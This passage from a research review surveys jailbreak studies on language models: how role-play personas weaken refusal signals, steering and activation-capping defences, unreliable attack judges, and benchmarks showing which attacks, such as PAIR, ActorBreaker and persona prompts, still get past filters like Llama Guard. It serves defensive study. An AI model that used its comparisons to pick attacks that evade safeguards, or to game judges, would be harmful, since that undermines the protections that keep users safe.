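On their own, the wrapper's three parts raise the rate of harmful answers by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points. Together they raise it by 66 points, compared with about 22 if their separate effects were added up. The persona has the smallest effect alone, but it adds 31 points when combined with the scenario and 25 when combined with the closing instructions. As with Zhang and colleagues' comic personas, a defence test that adds only a character description to each request would miss most of the effect role-play can have.

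With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raises the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raises it by 53.7 points. The interaction between the two, meaning the extra effect of one when the other is present, is +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it. The negative value probably reflects a ceiling effect, since the persona plus either one alone already produces harmful answers about half the time.

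These labels come from language models, which marked about 16% of their verdicts as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if every uncertain or "neither" verdict were wrong in the least favourable way. In that case, the scenario would still add at least 9.9 points and the closing instructions at least 17.9, but both interactions, and the effect of adding the persona to the scenario and closing instructions, could be positive or negative.

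### Edits that restore refusal

The scores so far are correlations. To test for a causal effect, Chowdhury and colleagues took the part of the harmful–benign difference that the wrapper had removed at the start of the answer, r − δ, and added it back in a single layer without changing the prompt. At the best setting on AdvBench, Llama refused 100% of the wrapped requests under all four wrappers, Gemma refused 92–100%, and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%. The edit raised Qwen3's refusal rate by 99 points under the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 points under the military one.

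These are best-case figures, because the researchers built the edit from the same requests they tested it on and afterwards chose the layer where it had the strongest effect. A second experiment built its edits from one set of requests and tested them on 258 others, although most of these had appeared in earlier stages of the project. Each edit moved the states towards their average for prompts that lacked one part of the wrapper. When the persona was absent, the edit for the scenario cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, and the edit for the closing instructions cut them by 11 to 35. When the persona was present, the effects ranged from large to none.

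The edits also made models refuse harmless requests. The scenario edit raised refusals of wrapped harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These extra refusals make it unusable as a defence, though it still provides evidence about causes.

In Llama, a narrower edit worked almost as well. The researchers recorded the outputs of three attention heads in one layer on a prompt without the scenario, then copied them into a run with the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while copying the outputs of two groups of randomly chosen heads produced no reduction. Refusals of benign requests hardly changed, but only 14.3% of the answers to those requests were useful before the edit, so the result does not show that the edit preserves useful answers. The experiments also did not establish that the heads act through the difference that the refusal-transfer score measures.

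### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the persona itself instead of the refusal. Developers train a chat model to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, and the researchers looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from it. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in each role.
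2. A judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
3. They averaged the states over the remaining answers to get one vector per role.
4. They subtracted the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles from the average state of the model's ordinary answers. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The axis is close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most. In all three models, roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end, while bards and ghosts lie far from it. This partly supports the assumption of separable personas in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, although a direction is not the same as a separate source of text. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise links persona-based jailbreaks to internal representations that overlap with those of characters learned in fine-tuning.

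Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' persona modulation dataset. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Pushing the states towards the assistant's end of the axis reduced harmful responses substantially but increased refusals only slightly. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked about disrupting businesses while playing a violent environmentalist, the edited model suggested boycotts.

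A constant push affects every response, including those that need no correction. Activation capping changes a state only when it has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the state, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along the axis, so the "cap" is actually a minimum. If τ is 5, the formula leaves a state that measures 7 along the axis unchanged and adds 3v to a state that measures 2, raising it to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play data, which is about where the assistant's average answer lies. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

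Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the starting rate was between 65% and 89%, roughly a quarter to a third of responses were still harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, and the jailbreaks were fixed attacks written years before the defence. An attacker could look for a persona that stays close to the assistant but still gives harmful answers.

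There is some evidence that such personas exist. In another experiment, Qwen first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. Answers far from the assistant's end of the axis were more often followed by harmful ones, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone did not determine harm, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

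### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan combined the two approaches. When a classifier judges a prompt harmful, their defence adds the refusal direction to the model's states throughout the answer. In Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate of prompts that dictate the opening of the answer from 98.0% to 5.0%, but the success rate of a role-play attack only fell from 81.5% to 30.0%.

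With the defence on, 169 of 200 answers to the role-play attack opened with a refusal or disclaimer, compared with 13 without it. But in 28 of those 169, the model explicitly disclaimed and then complied. The persona was still in the prompt, and the model returned to the role as it continued writing. Adding more of the refusal direction produced degenerate text instead of firmer refusals.

The researchers therefore calculated a second direction from how the role-play wrapper changes the states of a harmful prompt. They tested each edit separately and then both together. The table also includes a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, a conventional transformer.

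| Edit | Falcon-Mamba, role-play attack | Mistral-7B, stronger persona attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Amplify refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

(The 38.0% is higher than the 30.0% above because this experiment used a simpler version of the defence.) Suppressing the persona alone has almost no effect. The model leaves the role, but its tendency to refuse hasn't been strengthened, so it still answers. Once the refusal direction is strong enough, however, the persona brings back the harmful answer, and removing it more than halves the remaining ASR.

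Bosco and Srinivasan state that this fix does not generalise. It failed in different ways on two other kinds of model, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and it needs calibration for every model. On Mistral-7B, it was much less effective against the ordinary role-play attack (86.0% to 51.0%) than against the stronger one. It also depends on where the researchers measure the directions. In the residual stream of the transformers they tested, the persona and refusal directions largely coincide, so removing one cancels the other. The combined edit worked on Mistral only when they took the directions from the attention module's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream.

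### Do suffixes and role-play work in the same way?

Adversarial suffixes and role-play share at least one step. Suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and role-play weakens a closely related signal just before the answer begins. Strengthening refusal also works to some extent against both. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan's defence lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes from 22.0% to 6.0%, a relative reduction of 73%, compared with 63% for role-play. This difference is too small to suggest separate mechanisms.

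The results on Mistral-7B are harder to explain by a single mechanism. Adding the refusal direction lowered the attack success rate of GCG suffixes from 41.0% to 18.0%, but raised that of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%. This may be because GCG targets only the opening of the answer, so it loses most of its effect once the model opens with a refusal, while a persona continues to influence every later sentence. The Assistant Axis results also suggest that role-play does more than remove refusals, because moving a model back towards the assistant mostly changed what it said rather than whether it refused.

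Role-play and suffixes therefore seem to overlap only partly. A defence that strengthens the refusal signal could do well in a test with GCG and still fail against a persona, as it did on Mistral. The evidence is thin, however. Chowdhury and colleagues did not calculate their scores for adversarial suffixes, and Lu and colleagues tested capping only on personas. None of these studies measured how prompts from a trained attack generator affect a model's internal states. Such a prompt might behave like a GCG suffix, a persona or neither, depending on what the generator learned to write, so results from other attacks can't be assumed to apply to it.

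### What small open models can show about frontier systems

These experiments need white-box access, so outside researchers can run them only on open models. By changing one part of a prompt or one set of internal states and observing the effect, they can establish causes that they could not find through a chat window. They can also show that a proposed defence fails. The results are much less useful for predicting how often an attack would succeed on other models. The persona attack that succeeded 97.0% of the time on Mistral-7B succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with more safety training.

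Refusal rates also vary with model size. Under the red-team wrapper, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.5% of AdvBench requests, while the 70B version refused 64.8% and gave harmful answers to 34.2%. The two refusal rates come from different labelling methods, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. When the 70B model complied, its scores followed the usual pattern, with 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. The mechanism therefore seems to be more consistent across the two model sizes than the refusal rates are.

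Many frontier systems also reason at length before they answer, which gives them another chance to recognise a harmful request, but these studies barely cover this difference. Reasoning lowered Qwen3 14B's rate of harmful answers to wrapped AdvBench requests only from 97.4% to 91.1%, though this is one small model. Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no frontier models, and they name both as gaps. Developers of closed models could make the same measurements on their own systems, and could use capping without releasing any weights. For everyone else, the only direct evidence of a closed model's robustness is how it behaves under attack.

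## Scoring: whether an answer that is not a refusal is harmful

An attack's success rate depends on how a judge labels the responses, and a lenient judge can make an attack look much stronger than it is. One early paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the start of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result and read the full replies. Most were vague or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

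### The same attacks under three judges

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A classifier judge is a model trained on labelled responses. A rubric judge is a general-purpose model that grades each response against written criteria. Human labels are the usual standard for checking all three, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

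Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results with one automated judge of each kind. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three models. DeepInception is a template that asks for a science-fiction story with several characters and nested layers.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
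|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no harmful help. The classifier scores translation far higher than the rubric does and DeepInception far lower, so it is not simply stricter or more lenient. Without human labels for each response, the table doesn't show which of the two is right.

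### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how much a response would help an attacker. It has 313 requests that the major models refuse, each with an answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. A judge model rates whether the response refuses (0 or 1), how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

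score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does what Souly and colleagues call an empty jailbreak, an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing. In one of their examples, the model's output consists of a villain's laugh, a promise to comply and then repeated fragments of the question.

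The distinction between not refusing and answering harmfully matters for both role-play and trained adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues' comic personas prevented refusals but rarely produced harmful answers to plain requests. StrongREJECT, a stricter grader, lowered AdvPrompter's measured success on Vicuna-7B by 11 to 15 percentage points.

The models still look unsafe under stricter scoring. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested scored low on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, but an attacker who used the best one for each request would have averaged a score between 0.95 and 0.99.

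### How well judges agree with people

To check the judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and used the median rating. In the table, bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of 17 jailbreaks by their success on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

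| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching overstates how often attacks succeed and tends to rank them in the wrong order. The moderation filter flags very little, so its average error looks tolerable only because many responses were harmless. On responses that people rated as at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76.

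Xu and colleagues compared seven judges on 300 examples labelled by three experts. They report the gap between each judge's ASR and the human ASR, and F1, which is high only if a judge flags most of the harmful responses and few harmless ones. The best judge, a system in which several model agents assess each response, had an F1 of 0.99 and a gap of 0.34 points. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had an F1 of 0.90 and a gap of 8.33 points but used about one eighteenth as many tokens. Asking a language model a simple yes-or-no question gave a gap of 11.66 points. On Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the agent system and Llama Guard both scored 0.80, close to the human level of 0.84.

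The gap in ASR can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because false alarms and missed successes cancel out. A judge that makes ten errors in each direction has a gap of zero. For their main results, Xu and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge with Llama Guard as a second opinion, and had computer science students decide the cases where the two disagreed. This catches many errors, but not the ones that both judges make.

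In another comparison in *TRAP*, three people labelled the responses without seeing the automated verdicts. By their labels, 45.8% of the responses were harmful. *TRAP* also reports the share of responses that each automated judge flagged and the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless responses. Each judge's error rates can be calculated from these figures.

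| Judge | Responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 5% | 11% |
| TRAP's own judge | 32.5% | 11% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 52% | 2% |
| Keyword matching | 79.2% | 66% | 5% |

Llama Guard does much worse here than in Xu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different versions of Llama Guard and different responses, so a judge's accuracy on one collection is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Claude Opus 5 flagged only 5.0%, because the service that ran it declined to process part of the material. If testers count these cases as failed attacks, the judge's refusals lower the ASR just as the target model's refusals would.

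### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer may still be wrong, and few testers have the expertise to check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to decline questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to trigger the model's existing refusals, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. To check that the odd wording had not made a problem harder, they kept it only if the model could solve a version reworded with harmless subjects, such as unicorns.

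The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak. Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answers, so refusals do not count towards the tax. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but solves 45% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 50%. Putting many examples of compliance in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly, but PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

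Souly and colleagues had found the same effect in two other ways, by applying their jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. Refusals were not a factor in either test, so any loss of quality came from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce quality the most, which helps explain why keyword matching ranked attacks so badly.

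PAIR was nevertheless among the strongest attacks in StrongREJECT. The two results may be compatible because a small change in wording can alter the one right answer to a mathematics problem, while a slightly different harmful question can still get a specific and convincing answer. The rubric may also have given credit for wrong answers.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Anthropic models and measured accuracy on five sets of biology and other science questions. It tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best for each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The largest losses came from complex ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Role-play and similar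 attacks in ordinary language reduced accuracy by less than 10% in the models above Haiku.

These questions were multiple-choice. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model had to act as an agent. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the loss from trained attack generators has not been measured on these models. Even so, a developer can't assume that a role-play jailbreak of a capable model will produce poor answers.

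### Harmful content in fiction

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, model judges disagreed with people partly because of surface cues, such as an answer that opens with "sure", and harmful content inside a fictional setting. Fiction can mislead a judge in either direction. A scene in which a chemist prepares [forbidden substance] may name the substance and describe the danger without giving any usable steps, and a judge that reacts to the topic will flag it as harmful. If the chemist instead dictates an accurate procedure to an apprentice, a judge trained on plain answers may rate the scene harmless because it is a story. Either error could explain why DeepInception scored 0% with one judge and 37.3% with another.

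StrongREJECT instructs the judge to ignore anything irrelevant to the request and to treat a response with no helpful specifics as a refusal. This works for requests that seek instructions. But with harassment or propaganda, the text itself can do the harm, and a threatening letter is just as usable when a character wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against using one definition of success for every type of harm. This is relevant to persona attacks because many successful ones produce opinions, not instructions.

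### When the reward and the reported result share a judge

A trained attacker gets its reward from a judge's scores. If the judge gives high scores to any answer with a confident opening and numbered steps, the attacker can learn to elicit such answers even when they are harmless. If the same judge also measures the ASR, it will count those harmless answers as successes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness of this kind: inserting text into an answer can raise the score a model judge gives it.

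TRAP also uses the same judge for both training and evaluation, although it learns which of 164 strategies to use instead of training the model that writes the prompts. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, and the attack stops once the score reaches 7. The score is also the main part of the reward and determines the reported ASR. By this measure, TRAP beat four other attacks on six of seven target models, with an ASR of up to 97.9%. When nine judges rescored outputs from two of the target models, the ranking of the attacks changed, and no attack ranked first under every judge.

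TRAP's judge looks at the prompt as well as the response, so it can give a low score to prompts that reverse the text, as the rival FlipAttack does, even if the response is readable and has substance. On the human-labelled responses, the judge missed far more successes than it falsely reported. This is evidence against a general tendency to overstate success, but it does not show how accurate the judge is on responses that TRAP found by searching for high scores, where any inflation would be greatest.

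Using the same model to guide an attack's search and grade the final result does not always inflate the score. Nguyen and colleagues did this with PAIR, which still scored below average. They recommend a separate judge for the final result where possible. Hu and colleagues used one for Red-TTT, which kept its lead. But a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two language models may both give credit for the same surface features. Reading a sample by hand, as Shah and colleagues did for their persona attack, is a more independent check.

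### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the ASR. Let α be the true ASR, f the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, and u the share of harmful responses it misses. The measured rate is

m = (1 − u)α + f(1 − α)

and solving for α gives

α = (m − f) / (1 − u − f)

For the HarmBench classifier in the TRAP comparison, f is 3% and u is 13%. A measured ASR of 60% becomes 0.57 / 0.84, or 68%, which is about an eighth higher. A measured ASR of 5% becomes 0.02 / 0.84, or 2.4%, which is about half the measured value. A measured ASR of 2% gives a negative number, so the judge's false alarms alone could account for every reported success.

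The value of f is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 120 responses in which the classifier flagged 2 of the 65 harmless ones. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

| Measured ASR | Corrected, f = 1% | Corrected, f = 3% | Corrected, f = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 68% | 64% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% | 12% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 2.4% | below 0 |
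| 2% | 1.2% | below 0 | below 0 |

An attack that scores 60% is clearly effective whichever column is right. But if one defence cuts the ASR to 5% and another to 2%, this judge's scores cannot show that the second is better, or that either lets any harmful answers through.

The formula also requires the judge to err as often on new responses as on those used to check it. TRAP's judge flagged 11% of the harmless responses in the labelled set as harmful, yet it recorded no success in up to ten attempts at each of 520 requests to GPT-OSS-120B. A judge rarely mistakes a flat refusal for a success, so f is probably lower when a defence produces flat refusals than when it produces evasive or garbled answers.

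Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 50 attempts per request produce an ASR of 39.5% even when every response is harmless. Trained generators often get 100 attempts or more. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged. With one response per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric, while an informal reading by hand suggested about 42%.

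When the measured ASR is low, checking the successes by hand for false alarms takes little work. A test with 200 requests and an ASR of 5% has only ten to read. Finding successes that the judge missed requires reading a sample of the other 190 responses. When Zhang and colleagues checked their persona results, 4 of 50 responses that the judge had labelled "not harmful" were harmful. If that rate applied to the plain requests, where the measured ASR was 5%, the true ASR would be about 13%.

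## Defence tests with fixed attacks: what they include and leave out

A defence's measured robustness depends on the attacks in the test as well as on the judge. Most defence papers rely on fixed attacks, which take little compute to run and are easy to compare. Some of these tests include either role-play or trained attack generators, though critics often assume they include neither.

### What the original papers tested

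The table covers seven defences, three of them from 2026. SmoothLLM, the perplexity filter, Bosco and Srinivasan's combined edits and Lu and colleagues' activation capping appear above. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks random words, has the model fill the gaps and takes a vote. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) combines several existing defences into one pipeline. The attacks listed for the perplexity filter and the two newer smoothing methods are taken from the summary by Pratap and colleagues.

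| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Role-play | Trained attack generator | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (2023) | GCG, PAIR, RandomSearch, AmpleGCG | Only what PAIR writes | Yes, AmpleGCG | GCG succeeds less than 1% of the time |
| Perplexity filter (2023) | GCG, human-written prompts | Human-written prompts, which it missed | No | Nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000 |
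| Semantic Smoothing (2024) | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN | Through PAIR and AutoDAN | No | Best balance of robustness and normal performance among the defences compared |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing (2024) | GCG, PAIR | Only what PAIR writes | No | Success against both, but no certificate for jailbreaks |
| Refusal and persona edits (2026) | Dictated openings, GCG, role-play | Yes | No | Role-play falls from 81.5% to 17.5% on Falcon-Mamba |
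| Activation capping (2026) | Persona modulation | Yes | No | Nearly 60% fewer harmful responses |
| CASCADE pipeline (2026) | Adaptive, DSN, refusal suppression, SequentialBreak, ReNeLLM | Game scenarios; personas dropped after screening | AmpleGCG dropped after screening | Average success rate falls by 97.4% |

Despite their different names, RandomSearch, Adaptive and the LLM-Adaptive attack discussed below all come from the same 2024 paper, whose method optimises a suffix using token probabilities. "Adaptive" here means adapted to a target model. Luo and Han took a ready-made template and suffix from that project, so the attack is fixed in their tests.

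None of the seven papers tested its defence against both a hand-written persona and a trained attack generator. Only SmoothLLM tested against a trained generator, AmpleGCG, and its defence cut the generator's attack success rate (ASR) to near zero. Robey and colleagues first released the paper in 2023, before AmpleGCG existed, so the first version lacked this test and they must have added it in a revision.

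The AmpleGCG result is weak evidence about other trained generators because AmpleGCG's suffixes are gibberish like GCG's, and changing a few characters can break them. AdvPrompter's readable suffixes, or complete prompts from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, would be a harder test. The closest evidence comes from tests on PAIR, which also writes readable prompts. SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's ASR by 60% on average across four models, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. The perplexity filter lowered PAIR's ASR by only 32%.

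*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) uses attacks to build the defence. The method, RPO, looks for a protective suffix that the operator adds to every prompt. It alternates between two steps:

1. Add the current protective suffix to a harmful request, then apply or generate a jailbreak and select the worst case.
2. Change the suffix's tokens so that the model refuses despite the jailbreak.

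RPO can train on hand-written jailbreaks as well as optimised ones, so its training could include role-play. However, a suffix that works against one set of attacks may not work against another. When Luo and Han tested the published suffix on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with the five attacks in the table, it lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of only 2.2%.

### Thirteen attacks against five defences

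Papers that choose their own attacks are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues ran the same 13 attacks against five defences on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 200 HarmBench requests. The defences act at different points:

- Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt.
- Llama Guard screens the input.
- Hidden State Guard looks for signs of a harmful prompt in a model's internal states.
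- Aligner uses a second model to rewrite the answer.
- Circuit Breakers fine-tunes the model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output.

The survey lists 34 attacks, including DAN, the nested stories of DeepInception and two trained generators, AmpleGCG and Auto-RT. The 13-attack benchmark includes none of these four. It still has some role-play, because PAIR can write it and GPTFuzzer varies ready-made jailbreak prompts, many of which are probably role-play. But no attack in the benchmark is a standard persona prompt or comes from a trained attack generator.

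Xu and colleagues report a defence success rate, the share of an attack's successes that the defence removes. If α is the ASR without the defence and α_d is the ASR with it, the rate is

ν = (α − α_d) / α

This can hide the remaining risk. Blocking all the successes of an attack that rarely works matters less than blocking a quarter of the successes of one that usually works. The next table shows the results for Llama Guard on Llama 3 8B converted back to ASR, using α_d = α(1 − ν).

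| Attack | ASR, no defence | Successes removed | ASR, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 11.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flip (reversed text) | 19.5% | 95% | 1% |
| GPTFuzzer | 23.0% | 96% | 1% |
| CodeAttacker (code completion) | 57.5% | 93% | 4% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 15.5% | 67% | 5% |
| Multijail (translation) | 47.0% | 72% | 13% |
| CipherChat | 20.5% | 22% | 16% |
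| PAP (persuasion) | 39.0% | 36% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 68.0% | 52% | 33% |
| PAIR | 37.0% | 0% | 37% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.0% | 0% | 40% |
| ReNeLLM | 66.0% | 27% | 48% |

A paper that tested Llama Guard with only the first five attacks would have reported that the filter removed at least 93% of each attack's successes, with a maximum remaining ASR of 4%. Adding PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo raises the maximum to 40%, and adding the remaining attacks raises it to 48%.

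The five attacks would have looked like a reasonable choice because they use very different techniques and include the strongest attack on the undefended model. With the filter, LLM-Adaptive's success rate falls from 97% to zero, while PAIR, which ranks eighth without a defence, keeps all of its successes. An attack's strength against an undefended model is therefore a poor guide to its strength against a defended one.

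PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo both revise their prompts after seeing a response. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the attacks get feedback from the defended system, so they can keep revising until a prompt gets past the filter. This makes them partly adaptive, even though they weren't designed to beat Llama Guard. The exact zeros may be partly due to chance, since on Mistral the filter removed 25% of PAIR's successes and 31% of AutoDAN-Turbo's.

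The example shows how much the choice of attacks can matter, but the grid contains no personas or trained generators, so it does not measure the effect of leaving them out. Llama Guard might stop them easily or miss them as it missed PAIR.

The same conversion for all five defences on Llama 3 8B gives the following results.

| Defence | Average ASR | Maximum ASR | Strongest attack | Maximum without ActorBreaker |
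|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 97% | LLM-Adaptive | 97% |
| Self-Reminder | 5% | 26% | ActorBreaker | 14% |
| Hidden State Guard | 5% | 37% | ActorBreaker | 24% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12% | 51% | ActorBreaker | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 17% | 48% | ReNeLLM | 48% |
| Aligner | 23% | 67% | ActorBreaker | 40% |

Every defence greatly lowers the average attack success rate, but at least one attack still succeeds against each defence on a quarter of requests or more. ActorBreaker, which spreads the harmful request over a conversation, is the strongest attack against four of the five defences. Without it, the highest success rate against Aligner would fall by 27 percentage points, while the highest against Llama Guard would not change.

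Xu and colleagues conclude that input filters such as Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard work best. The averages support this for Hidden State Guard but not for Llama Guard on this model. The ranking also depends on the model. Self-Reminder has the lowest maximum on Llama, but on Mistral it reduced PAIR's successes by only 15% and PAP's by 1%, and it did not reduce Flip's or DrAttack's.

The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. For undefended Mistral on HarmBench, the paper gives two sets of results that differ by up to 25 percentage points for the same attack (73% and 48% for CodeAttacker). Llama Guard also served as the second judge. Xu and colleagues checked for side effects using tasks such as mathematics and logic problems. Most of the defences hardly affected performance on these tasks, but such tasks rarely look harmful, so this is weak evidence about how often a defence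 refuses harmless requests.

### An audit with public jailbreak prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested the kind of prompt the grid mostly leaves out. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. Many use role-play or personas, others use hypothetical scenarios or reworded requests, and none comes from a trained attack generator.

The audit covers six defences that work on the input. It tests five of them on the 100 prompts, one prompt at a time, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It tests the sixth, which monitors whole conversations, on a separate set of attacks. Llama Guard labels the responses, and three people checked a subset of the labels. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

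| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
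| Average | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

On average, none of the defences helps much. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions behind each one. Some defences try to break, erase or detect a garbled suffix, which a fluent story doesn't have. Paraphrasing the prompt doesn't help much either, because a faithful paraphrase of the story keeps the harmful request. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, which makes their explanation more convincing than one invented afterwards.

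However, they overstate how far the defences' original tests were limited to attacks that manipulate tokens. They put PAIR in this group, but PAIR produces ordinary sentences, and Robey and colleagues call it a semantic attack. SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing had therefore already been tested on readable jailbreaks, though not on a collection of hand-written personas.

The averages also include four models that refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so any evidence of protection has to come from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite. These old public prompts were too weak to test the four models, which were still vulnerable to other attacks. In the multi-turn tests, where attackers split the request over four messages, the ASR was 76% on DeepSeek-R1, 35% on Qwen, 21% on Gemma and 5% on OLMo, even with the monitor running.

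### Did the defences make models less safe?

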